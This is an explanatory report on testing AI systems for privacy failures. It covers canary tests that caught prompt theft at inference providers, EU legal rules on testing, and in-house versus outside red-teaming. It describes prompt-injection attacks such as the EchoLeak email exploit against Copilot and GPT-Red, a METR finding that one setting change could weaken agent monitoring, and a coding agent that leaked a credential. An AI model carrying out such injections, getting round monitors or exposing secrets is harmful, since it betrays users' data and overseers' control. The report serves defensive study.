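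The test needed so many prompts because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure such as a leak. If a thief copies one request in 10,000 at random and tries every key he finds, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching him.

### Opened links and used keys

Opening a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than using a planted key, because security scanners, web search tools and preview generators open links automatically. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), one large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after the team had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service, which shows that the provider kept the link but not that anyone stole it.

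Logging in with somebody else's key is much harder to explain innocently. A security program might check whether an exposed key still works, but that check doesn't require searching the account for more passwords or creating new users. The table shows how strongly each kind of event supports a finding of theft.

| What the tester sees | Possible innocent explanation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
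| Someone opens the link within seconds | A safety scan, a preview or a search tool | A system processed the link |
| Someone opens the link days later | A delayed scan of stored links | Someone kept the link after the request |
| Someone tries the key once | A program that checks for exposed keys | Someone extracted the key from the prompt |
| Someone uses the key to look for data or create users | None that is plausible | Someone is misusing the contents of the prompt |

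But an unused key is weak evidence that nobody stole the data, because a thief who wanted medical details would have no reason to try an AWS key, and a careful thief might recognise it as bait. The study is therefore more likely to detect people who want passwords than people who want gossip, diagnoses or material for blackmail. To detect the second group, a tester could plant an invented patient's email address, used nowhere else, and see whether anyone writes to it.

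### Thieves at three providers

Dragos found thieves taking data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. During a few short periods in late October, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in one request to one provider. In the largest breach, the thief stole every one of those requests. Some keys were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the thief was copying traffic as it arrived.

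The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and further secrets, and tried to create new users to keep access. This activity produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets sent to two of the providers also turned up together on one rented server, which suggests the same attacker broke into both.

The stolen requests were bait, but the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too. The evidence is strong for the October periods, when the thieves took all of about 200 planted requests. If they had copied only half the traffic, they would almost never have caught every planted request by chance. They may have kept only the prompts that contained something resembling a key, but to find those they had to search the other prompts too, including any about personal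 matters such as a marriage.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were sent with the zero-retention setting on. Moore commented, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The setting limits what a provider stores afterwards, so it doesn't stop a thief from copying prompts as they arrive.

Together AI, a US company that runs models for customers, disclosed in its notice *Security event* that some prompts sent in June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.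 The dates roughly match the earliest breach in the Dragos study, but Dragos has not named its three providers.

Together says it was authorised to collect the samples, but a customer thinking only about the model would not have guessed that a test repository held a copy of their prompt.

### Resellers who read the prompts

Other people got hold of prompts without breaking into anything. One online marketplace for AI services sends requests to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Dragos found sellers there who switched on logging and collected customers' prompts. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in manually.

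A customer could end up with such a seller without choosing the marketplace. One of the keys the French seller tried had gone to a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

Unlike the thieves at the three providers, these sellers were entitled to receive the prompts, but only to produce answers. Searching the prompts for passwords therefore violated contextual integrity.

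### Requests marked for zero data retention

Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI developer had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the figure was about two-thirds. This gives no sign that these settings protected users, but it doesn't show that they made link-opening more likely, because the marked requests may have used different models or routes.

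Dragos did not name the company in its post. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) reports that Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November. The router OpenRouter had already begun emailing customers about MiniMax on 21 November. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that each email listed how many requests that customer had sent to MiniMax models, which companies had handled them and when.

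According to the email, three providers, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, told OpenRouter that they had forwarded requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself. The links were opened in the same pattern whether a request went to MiniMax directly or through one of these companies. When the researcher ran the same test on other models at the same providers, nobody opened the links, with one exception. Both results point to MiniMax as the source.

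The visits came 40 to 130 hours after the requests, so someone must have kept the links for days. But nobody had used the planted AWS keys in these tests. The tests are therefore strong evidence that MiniMax retained data, but much weaker evidence of theft.

MiniMax explained in a notice on 24 November, summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. MiniMax said it had switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and had deleted the recorded links. Apart from the visits to links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

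That would explain many of the automatic visits, but it is a weaker explanation for what happened on Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat service. Someone posted a planted link there 24 days after the team had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the person could also have found the complete link in a security log, so the event doesn't prove that anyone had the rest of the prompt. It does suggest that people, not only a scanner, were looking at material from a customer's request.

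The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, adds that MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu link or on attempts to download private software code mentioned in the prompts. The researchers saw these attempts after the link visits had stopped on 22 October.

Even if MiniMax stored only links, some customers had reason to worry, because a link to a shared folder often works for anyone who has it. If a user pastes such a link to his medical records into a prompt, storing the link can expose the records.

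### What the companies changed

OpenRouter's statement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company removed three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each a connection to a particular model at a particular provider), and notified all customers who might be affected. The researchers had flagged some of the providers behind these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven failures. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found to be breached.

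OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether providers forward requests to companies that customers don't know about. An endpoint must pass a review before it regains zero-retention status. Atlas Cloud stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed.

Dragos sells security services and benefits from alarming findings, but the companies' statements support important parts of its account. MiniMax acknowledged opening links from zero-retention requests, and OpenRouter acted after its own investigations. The evidence for the details of the three break-ins comes more from Dragos alone, because it has not named the providers.

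OpenRouter handled customers' requests every day and had published which endpoints offered zero retention, but it changed 125 of those labels only after an outsider's test. Continuous testing should shorten that delay if providers can't tell test prompts from real ones. A dishonest provider that learned to recognise the canaries could ignore them and keep reading real prompts.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

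Outside researchers also look for flaws in finished assistants. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published details of EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. An outsider could send an employee a specially written email, and Copilot could then pass information from the material it was using to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. In a personnel department, that material might include sick notes, salaries and complaints about colleagues.

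Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately and published it after Microsoft had fixed it. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, but outsiders can't check this because only Microsoft has the logs. Aim Labs had shown that an attacker could obtain the data, whereas the Dragos team had watched thieves use what they stole.

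## What do laws and contracts require and allow?

The law can give a developer a reason to test its own model for privacy failures without requiring it to let anyone else test it. In Europe, data protection law gives developers a strong reason to test for memorised data. The main commitments to use outside testers are voluntary and focus mainly on risks other than privacy. Outsiders who test without an invitation have to consider the developer's terms of service, computer-misuse law and the rights of anyone whose data they extract.

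### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal information but not anonymous information. A developer that can show its trained model is anonymous would therefore not have to handle, for example, a request from Maria Keller to delete her phone number from the model's weights.

In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two risks are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that someone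 obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available.

Because the standard protects every person, a good average score is not enough if the model has memorised even one person's number. The EDPB doesn't say what probability counts as insignificant, so a developer can't calculate in advance how many clean test results it needs.

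An output filter doesn't show that a model is anonymous either, because the assessment has to cover direct access to the model as well as queries. If someone could reasonably obtain the weights and recover Maria's number from them, the model is not anonymous, even if the chatbot refuses to reveal the number. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

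### The attacks a developer should have tested

When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, authorities should look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of its tests. The EDPB lists attacks that the tests could cover:

- membership inference, and attribute inference (working out a missing fact about someone in the training data)
- exfiltration and regurgitation of training data
- model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to features of its training data) and reconstruction of training records

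The list is incomplete, and developers are not required to use it. A good result is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried, so a clean report from 2024 is little evidence that the model resists an attack researchers discovered in 2026.

The developer should also keep records of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results and the threat model behind its safeguards. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the safeguards work, it can conclude, without first extracting personal data from the model, that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

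None of this requires every developer to run the tests. A developer can instead accept that its model contains personal data and comply with the GDPR, which requires, among other things, a lawful reason to use the data and respect for people's rights over it. The listed attacks also concern only training data, so they would not reveal an assistant that tells a landlord about his tenant's depression, although the GDPR can apply to that disclosure too.

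### The French guidance and test library

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has set out a procedure for applying the opinion. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says that a developer that trains a model on personal data should always analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model. If the developer concludes that it doesn't, the developer's records must in most cases include the results of attack tests.

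Whether a test is needed depends on warning signs such as names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicated or unusual records, a large number of weights relative to the amount of data, and no differential privacy. In the CNIL's example, an organisation that trains a large language model on huge collections of unaltered web text needs to run attack tests. A test may still be needed when none of the warning signs are present.

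The CNIL recommends trying easy attacks before harder ones. If an early attack extracts personal data, the developer can stop and treat every type of data in the training set as extractable. One easy attack can therefore be enough to show that a model is not anonymous, whereas it may take many resource-intensive attacks to show that it is.

The guidance also covers products built around a model that is not anonymous. Using such a product can sometimes fall outside the GDPR if it has strong protections against extraction, but a provider claiming this must always include attack tests on the whole product. The CNIL recommends giving customers enough documentation to check the claim. A clinic buying a chatbot, for example, could then ask for the test results.

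Many companies would struggle to run these tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) attributes this to scattered research, experimental code that needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and the lack of a standard way to write the tests. PANAME is a project to build a shared software library for the tests. The CNIL runs it with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital expertise centre PEReN and a publicly funded research project.

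In early 2026, the partners invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library, unpaid, before its planned release in autumn 2026. Applicants state on the form in the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) whether they can give the library access to internal values of their model and supply reference models for comparison. Someone with only a chatbot account could not run the library's more demanding tests, so it will probably be most useful to developers and to outsiders studying open-weight models.

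### Two drafts from July 2026

The EDPB has since drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which bear on the dispute over memorisation and guesswork. Under these guidelines, a fact inferred about a person counts against anonymity only if the inference depends on the data under examination and could not come from general knowledge. One way to check is to compare the result with one produced without that person's records.

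Suppose a developer trains two models, one with the parents' contact list and one without it. If both output maria.keller@gmail.com, the address is a guess based on how people usually form addresses, and it doesn't show that the first model contains Maria's data. If only the first model completes her mobile number, that is strong evidence that it contains her data. Retraining a large model to check one person is rarely practical. A developer who can't make this comparison may instead show that the answer could have come from general knowledge, and tests on similar people outside the training data would help.

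Under the draft, it also matters whether an attacker can tell which answers are right. In one of its examples, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can only guess which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. By contrast, an attacker can check a phone number by calling it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, so a model that passes the test today could fail it later even if its weights don't change.

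The GDPR generally prohibits using sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, without a special justification. But a developer that downloads much of the web will collect some of this data by accident. The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, describes when authorities might apply the ban less strictly to such accidental collection.

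To benefit, the developer should filter the data before and after collection, test the model, and provide assurance that it resists the best current privacy attacks. Once the model is in use, whoever runs it should constantly monitor its output and act immediately if sensitive data appears. This draft would make testing a condition for using the data at all, which is a stronger incentive to test than the prospect of having a model declared anonymous.

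### Who has to use outside testers

The EDPB's 2024 opinion lets authorities consider audits by the developer's own staff or by outsiders, so a developer can satisfy it without hiring an outside auditor. Two voluntary agreements do call for outsiders to take part.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models for "systemic" risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. They can skip independent testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator.

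Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Privacy appears only among the further examples that a company should consider when it looks for other systemic risks. The commitment therefore includes an outside privacy test only if the company decides that its model poses a systemic risk to privacy.

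Six companies have signed a White House accord dating from September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies promised that each would have an in-house team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are also to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance.

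The White House statement, as Reuters reports it, says the planned controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". It doesn't mention privacy. An auditor could reasonably apply this to an agent that opens a private folder it was not supposed to use, but a chatbot that recites Maria's phone number has not accessed any system. Each company will choose and pay its auditor, so the auditors will be contracted testers, and their independence will depend on terms the companies have not announced.

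| Document | Legal force | Does it call for outside testers? | Does it cover privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB opinion, 2024 | Guides the authorities that enforce the GDPR | No, but outside audits count | Yes, for training data |
| EDPB web-scraping guidelines, 2026 | Draft guidance on the GDPR | No | Yes, with strict conditions for sensitive data |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary | Yes, with exceptions | Only if the company identifies a systemic risk to privacy |
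| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, by 31 December 2026 | Not mentioned in the December statement |

### Testing without permission

Suppose a university researcher wants to find out whether a commercial chatbot has memorised private phone numbers. She opens an ordinary account and writes a program to send the chatbot 100,000 prompts.

An external researcher who tests a model for privacy failures may be breaking her contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that such terms, read broadly, can deter researchers. The developer could close her account, which would end the study even if the matter never went to court.

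Computer-misuse law is a separate risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not merely when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. This helps a researcher who only sends prompts through her own account. The law is less clear about jailbreaks, or about looking inside a database that a company left open by mistake.

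In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing under that act, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

If the attack works, the researcher has real people's phone numbers, and data protection law applies to her as well. The CNIL warned volunteers for its PANAME trial that extraction tests can themselves count as processing personal data. Each volunteer is legally responsible for its own tests and must use lawfully obtained models and data, document its legal basis, work in a secure environment, restrict access to authorised staff and keep a record of what they do. It must not use the results to make decisions about individuals, so an employer could not act on what a test revealed about an employee's health.

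The CNIL accepts that the trial can count as scientific research, which the GDPR treats more favourably. This is encouraging for university researchers, but the CNIL's reasoning relies partly on the trial's shared method, public backing and plan to publish the lessons, so someone who extracts phone numbers out of curiosity could not make the same case. The EDPB has also drafted guidelines on personal data in scientific research, which were open for comment until 25 June (Digital Watch, *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*).

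The GDPR normally requires anyone who obtains personal data indirectly to inform the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A researcher with 10,000 old text fragments could probably rely on that exception. If she has extracted only Maria's name and working mobile number, she will find it harder to argue that telling Maria would take too much effort. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using canaries or volunteers' data, but then they can't show that the model has memorised data about people who never agreed to take part.

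### Protection for people who report flaws

Longpre and Appel summarise proposals from a 34-author paper. Researchers would report problems on a standard form that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policies it breaks. For problems in a model's output, the report should also state how often they occur. "The model gave a private phone number in 12 of 1,000 attempts" is much more useful to a developer than one screenshot. For a leak like this, the researcher could mask most of the number's digits in the main report and send the full prompt only to the staff who need it.

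Under the proposals, each developer would also set up a disclosure programme with published rules for testers and a way to report flaws anonymously. Many companies provide only an email address, and their bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, often cover only security. Such a bounty might not cover a model reciting a memorised phone number, because nobody has broken into a system.

Developers would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the published rules. This would remove a serious threat, but a developer can only give up its own claims. It can't promise that a prosecutor won't pursue a case, and it can't waive Maria's rights over her phone number. A promise not to sue also doesn't prevent the developer from closing a researcher's account, so a useful safe harbour would need to cover account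 closures too.

The remaining proposal is a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected company, because similar models often share flaws. For example, two developers that trained on the same web pages may both have memorised the parents' list. The centre would also decide how long to wait before making a flaw public. For privacy leaks, it would need to limit who receives the personal details.

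Staff from Google and Microsoft helped write the paper, but that doesn't commit either company to its proposals. Four months later, the EU's code of practice came out with a commitment close to a safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access for monitoring systemic risks.

In return, the evaluators must not deliberately and unlawfully access confidential user data. If they come across such data, they must collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while Meta refused. The promise is narrower than what Longpre and Appel propose, because it doesn't clearly protect a university group that studies memorised phone numbers through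 ordinary accounts.

### Why developers keep results confidential

Developers have good reasons to withhold some test results. A published attack can expose people's data before the developer and other companies with vulnerable models have fixed the flaw, so Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days before describing how to extract training data from ChatGPT. Published test questions can also end up in training data, which makes the next test easier to pass. The results may also contain personal information. These reasons justify delaying publication or removing details, but a developer could still publish the number of prompts and the leak rate.

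Lawsuits are another concern because a report that a model recites private phone numbers could help people who sue the developer. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A developer may therefore have its lawyers commission red-teaming and receive the report.

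Privilege covers what the company and its lawyers say to each other, not the underlying facts, so opponents in court can still ask engineers whether the model leaks phone numbers. Hiring testers through a lawyer also may not protect their report. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the firm had worked under the direction of the bank's lawyers. The bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if the bank had not expected to be sued.

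Under the GDPR, a developer will usually have to show its attack tests and results to persuade a European authority that its model is anonymous. If it withholds them as privileged, the authority may conclude that the developer has not proved its claim.

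## What does each kind of tester do better, and how can the work be divided?

In-house staff can start earliest and see the most, while independent testers have the least reason to play down a failure and the most freedom to publish it. Contracted testers fall somewhere in between, depending on their contracts. No published study appears to have given an in-house and an external privacy team the same model, time and access and compared their findings, so the case for each rests on its access, its incentives and individual examples.

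| | In-house staff | Contracted testers | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, including training data and logs | Whatever the contract allows, often an unreleased model without its training data | Usually the public product, or the weights of an open-weight model |
| Independence | Low, because their employer wants to launch | Depends on who selects, pays and briefs them | High, unless they rely on the developer for accounts or credits |
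| Expertise | How the system works | Chosen for the task, such as medicine or hacking | Their own specialisms, which the developer may lack |
| Timing | From before training until after launch | Mostly shortly before launch | Mostly after launch |
| Cost to the developer | Salaries and computing, but repeats are cheap | High for each campaign | Low, because the testers find their own funding |
| Personal data and trade secrets | Can stay on company systems, though staff may see them | Protected by contract and limits on access | Few trade secrets at risk, but real people's data may end up on testers' machines |
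| Repeatability | High | Low after the contract ends, unless the developer keeps the tests | Uncertain, because products change and accounts can close |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | The contract decides | High, within the law |

### The case for in-house testing

In-house testers can fix the failures they find, which outsiders can only report. For example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models through prompt injection. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting an assistant to send out private data, and may alter one thing the assistant will read, such as an email. It tries attacks on the assistant, processes the responses and submits its best attempt. Training rewards GPT-Red for succeeding and the assistant for resisting and finishing its original task, so both improve. OpenAI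 then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An outside team could not have done this without access to OpenAI's training process and a very large computing budget.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red also succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a test on GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for outside human attackers. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on its own copy of a public competition. People had already designed the scenarios and goals, so the result shows GPT-Red is good at exploiting a known kind of weakness. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

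In OpenAI's account of external red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues recommend in-house testers for early tests that help decide what outsiders should look at, and for work where trade secrets or legal problems make outside testing impractical. Privacy tests often fall into the second group. For example, OpenAI replays users' de-identified conversations with a new model, and giving those conversations to outside testers would expose them to more people.

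### The case for outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for using outsiders: to discover new risks, to find ways around safeguards, to add specialist knowledge, and to get an independent assessment of the model. In one example, outsiders testing OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past a block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. In another, scientists checked the o1 models' advice on laboratory safety.

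A developer could get some of these benefits by hiring more varied staff, but that wouldn't make its testers independent, because they would still work under pressure to launch. A university group that finds a serious leak gets a publication. This incentive can bias outsiders too, since a dramatic leak is easier to publish than a test that finds nothing.

Outsiders can also notice things that insiders have stopped questioning. In March 2026, an employee of the non-profit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity and make monitoring much less likely. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot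 without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so finding it depended on giving an outsider inside access.

Besides the cost and short duration of outside red-teaming, OpenAI acknowledges that as models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. In privacy tests, they may need local knowledge. A tester unfamiliar with a small island may not realise that its ferry timetable and a pattern of night shifts point to one nurse.

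### How independent are contracted testers?

Developers exert control even before testing starts. At OpenAI, staff set the priorities and outsiders then refine or expand them, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). This is efficient because staff know the model, but it can also lead outsiders to miss what staff overlooked. OpenAI's list of test areas, for example, gives privacy little coverage.

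Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers set the terms of outside evaluations whether they pay the evaluators or merely invite them. Developers have reportedly restricted information and set very short deadlines. The pool of qualified evaluators is also small and overlaps with developers' staff, so outside evaluators may share their friends and assumptions. Brundage and colleagues add that many experts own shares in the companies.

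Contracted testing can still be useful. METR needed Anthropic's permission for access, but its published findings included weaknesses in Anthropic's systems.

Some conflicts of interest are easier to reduce than others. Brundage and colleagues recommend listing them in public registers, limiting the other services auditors can sell to the same company, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. The AEF-1 standard requires AI evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but a firm that earns half its income from one developer still has a reason to please that developer.

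Kalkar and colleagues propose going further and paying evaluators from a common fund. If a developer disputed a finding, the fund's administrator would choose other evaluators to review it. In a smaller step, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire financially independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. These audits will concern catastrophic risks, so they may not cover privacy failures such as a leaked phone number.

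### What red-teaming reports leave out

Even a fully independent red team can produce a report that is hard to interpret. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, examined six exercises, mostly run by AI companies. Some had a specific goal, such as finding risks to national security, while others had the broad goal of finding "harmful" behaviour. Examples of the bad behaviour found were published for only three of the six exercises.

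Time limits also led some testers to keep returning to topics where they could easily get harmful answers and to avoid harder ones. This is a particular problem for privacy, because a tester hired for an afternoon can get a model to write an insult much faster than she can find out whether a phone number came from its training data.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of safety that gives little protection. They studied six cases, involving early systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and relied on what companies had disclosed, so the companies may have done more than the study found. The criticism applies equally to in-house and outside teams, since both can test without a clear question to answer.

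To address this, they propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. For the email assistant, the organisers might state that the attacker is a stranger who can send the user one message, that the testers have 40 hours to test the finished product, and that any leak of a medical detail counts as a failure. Afterwards, the organisers would report who will fix each problem, how someone will check the fix, and how many attempts the testers made, so that readers can tell whether "no leaks found" is based on 10 attempts or 10,000.

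### What outsiders miss without deeper access

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. They explain that testers with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for attacks, instead of guessing at wordings. These testers can also train the model a little further, which may bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. Further training could show that a model that refuses to give Maria's number still has it stored.

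Access to training data and documents also lets testers trace a leak to its source and choose tests that the developer hasn't already run. For example, a tester who learns that a developer removed duplicate web pages but not duplicate emails would start with the emails.

Black-box testing can still show that a failure exists. Nasr and colleagues extracted personal details from ChatGPT with ordinary queries, and Dragos found stolen prompts without access to any provider's systems. But when such a test finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the model has no leak or she used the wrong prompts. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

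Adan and colleagues note that developers decide whether to grant deeper access. The safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose would help outsiders who test without that access.

### GPT-6 Astra, tested from inside and outside

OpenAI published both an in-house and an external result for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection. This is one of the few cases where readers can compare the two kinds of result on a similar property of the same model.

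| | OpenAI's in-house test | Gray Swan's external test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | 1,810 selected attacks from public competitions |
| What the score measures | Share of single attempts that the model resists | Estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 8.5% |

A score of 99.79% means 0.21% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be at most 15 × 0.21%, or 3.15%. Gray Swan's 8.5% is well above that, so the number of attempts explains only part of the difference. On average, each of Gray Swan's attacks must have had at least a 0.57% chance of success (8.5% divided by 15), nearly three times the in-house rate.

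For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of attempts could explain the whole difference between the in-house and Gray Swan results. At the in-house failure rate of 3.77%, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts could be as high as 57%, and Gray Swan measured 27.0%. From the older model to the newer one, the in-house failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, while Gray Swan's figure fell to about a third.

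One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker and then tested it with attacks of the same general kind. With GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, so the test attacks were new to the model but came from the same source. Gray Swan's attacks came from people with their own techniques. The two tests also used different scenarios, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from training.

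The external test was not fully independent either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large competition in the series, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. OpenAI and other developers helped design the scenarios and sponsor the event, and each received the attacks on its own models. But the contestants were competing for a $40,000 prize pool, which gave them a good reason to find failures.

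The competition's rules could have raised or lowered the success rate. Contestants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would rarely know that much. But the attacks in Gray Swan's test of Astra came from competitions held before Astra was released, so nobody had adapted them to it. An attacker who could study Astra's replies might do better.

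An external test loses value unless someone keeps renewing it, because developers that receive the attacks can train on them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI has had to replace in-house tests for a similar reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on an older test of attacks through connected services. OpenAI dropped that test from the Astra card because it no longer distinguished between recent models.

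Neither result measures privacy alone. Gray Swan's scenarios included destroyed data, compromised systems and unauthorised payments as well as data theft, and OpenAI published no separate figure for theft. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach.

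The way a test defines success can also hide privacy failures. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also met conditions such as hiding the attack from the user. If an assistant sent a woman's medical letter to a stranger and then told her so, the attack might not count, even though the stranger would have the letter. Neither test covers leaks that happen without an attacker.

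### Secure access as a middle course

Casper and colleagues describe ways for outsiders to run deeper tests than a chat window allows, without the developer handing over its data or letting the model leave its machines. A tester could send her analysis through an interface that runs it on the real model but doesn't let her copy the weights. Or she could write the test using a mock model and invented data, then have the developer run it on the real model and data. The second method suits tests involving private emails because she never sees them, but she has to trust the developer to run the test as written.

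Outsiders can also work at the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees doing comparable work. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. The outsiders may use the company's computers, work under supervision and have their notes checked before they leave. Research centres that hold health records use similar checks. In a privacy test, a tester could compare the model's output with real training emails in a secure room and leave with only the number of matches.

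Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, since a visiting evaluator may overhear conversations about unrelated work. But employees can also take secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators wait for a set period before joining a rival company, which could make them less risky than employees who can move immediately.

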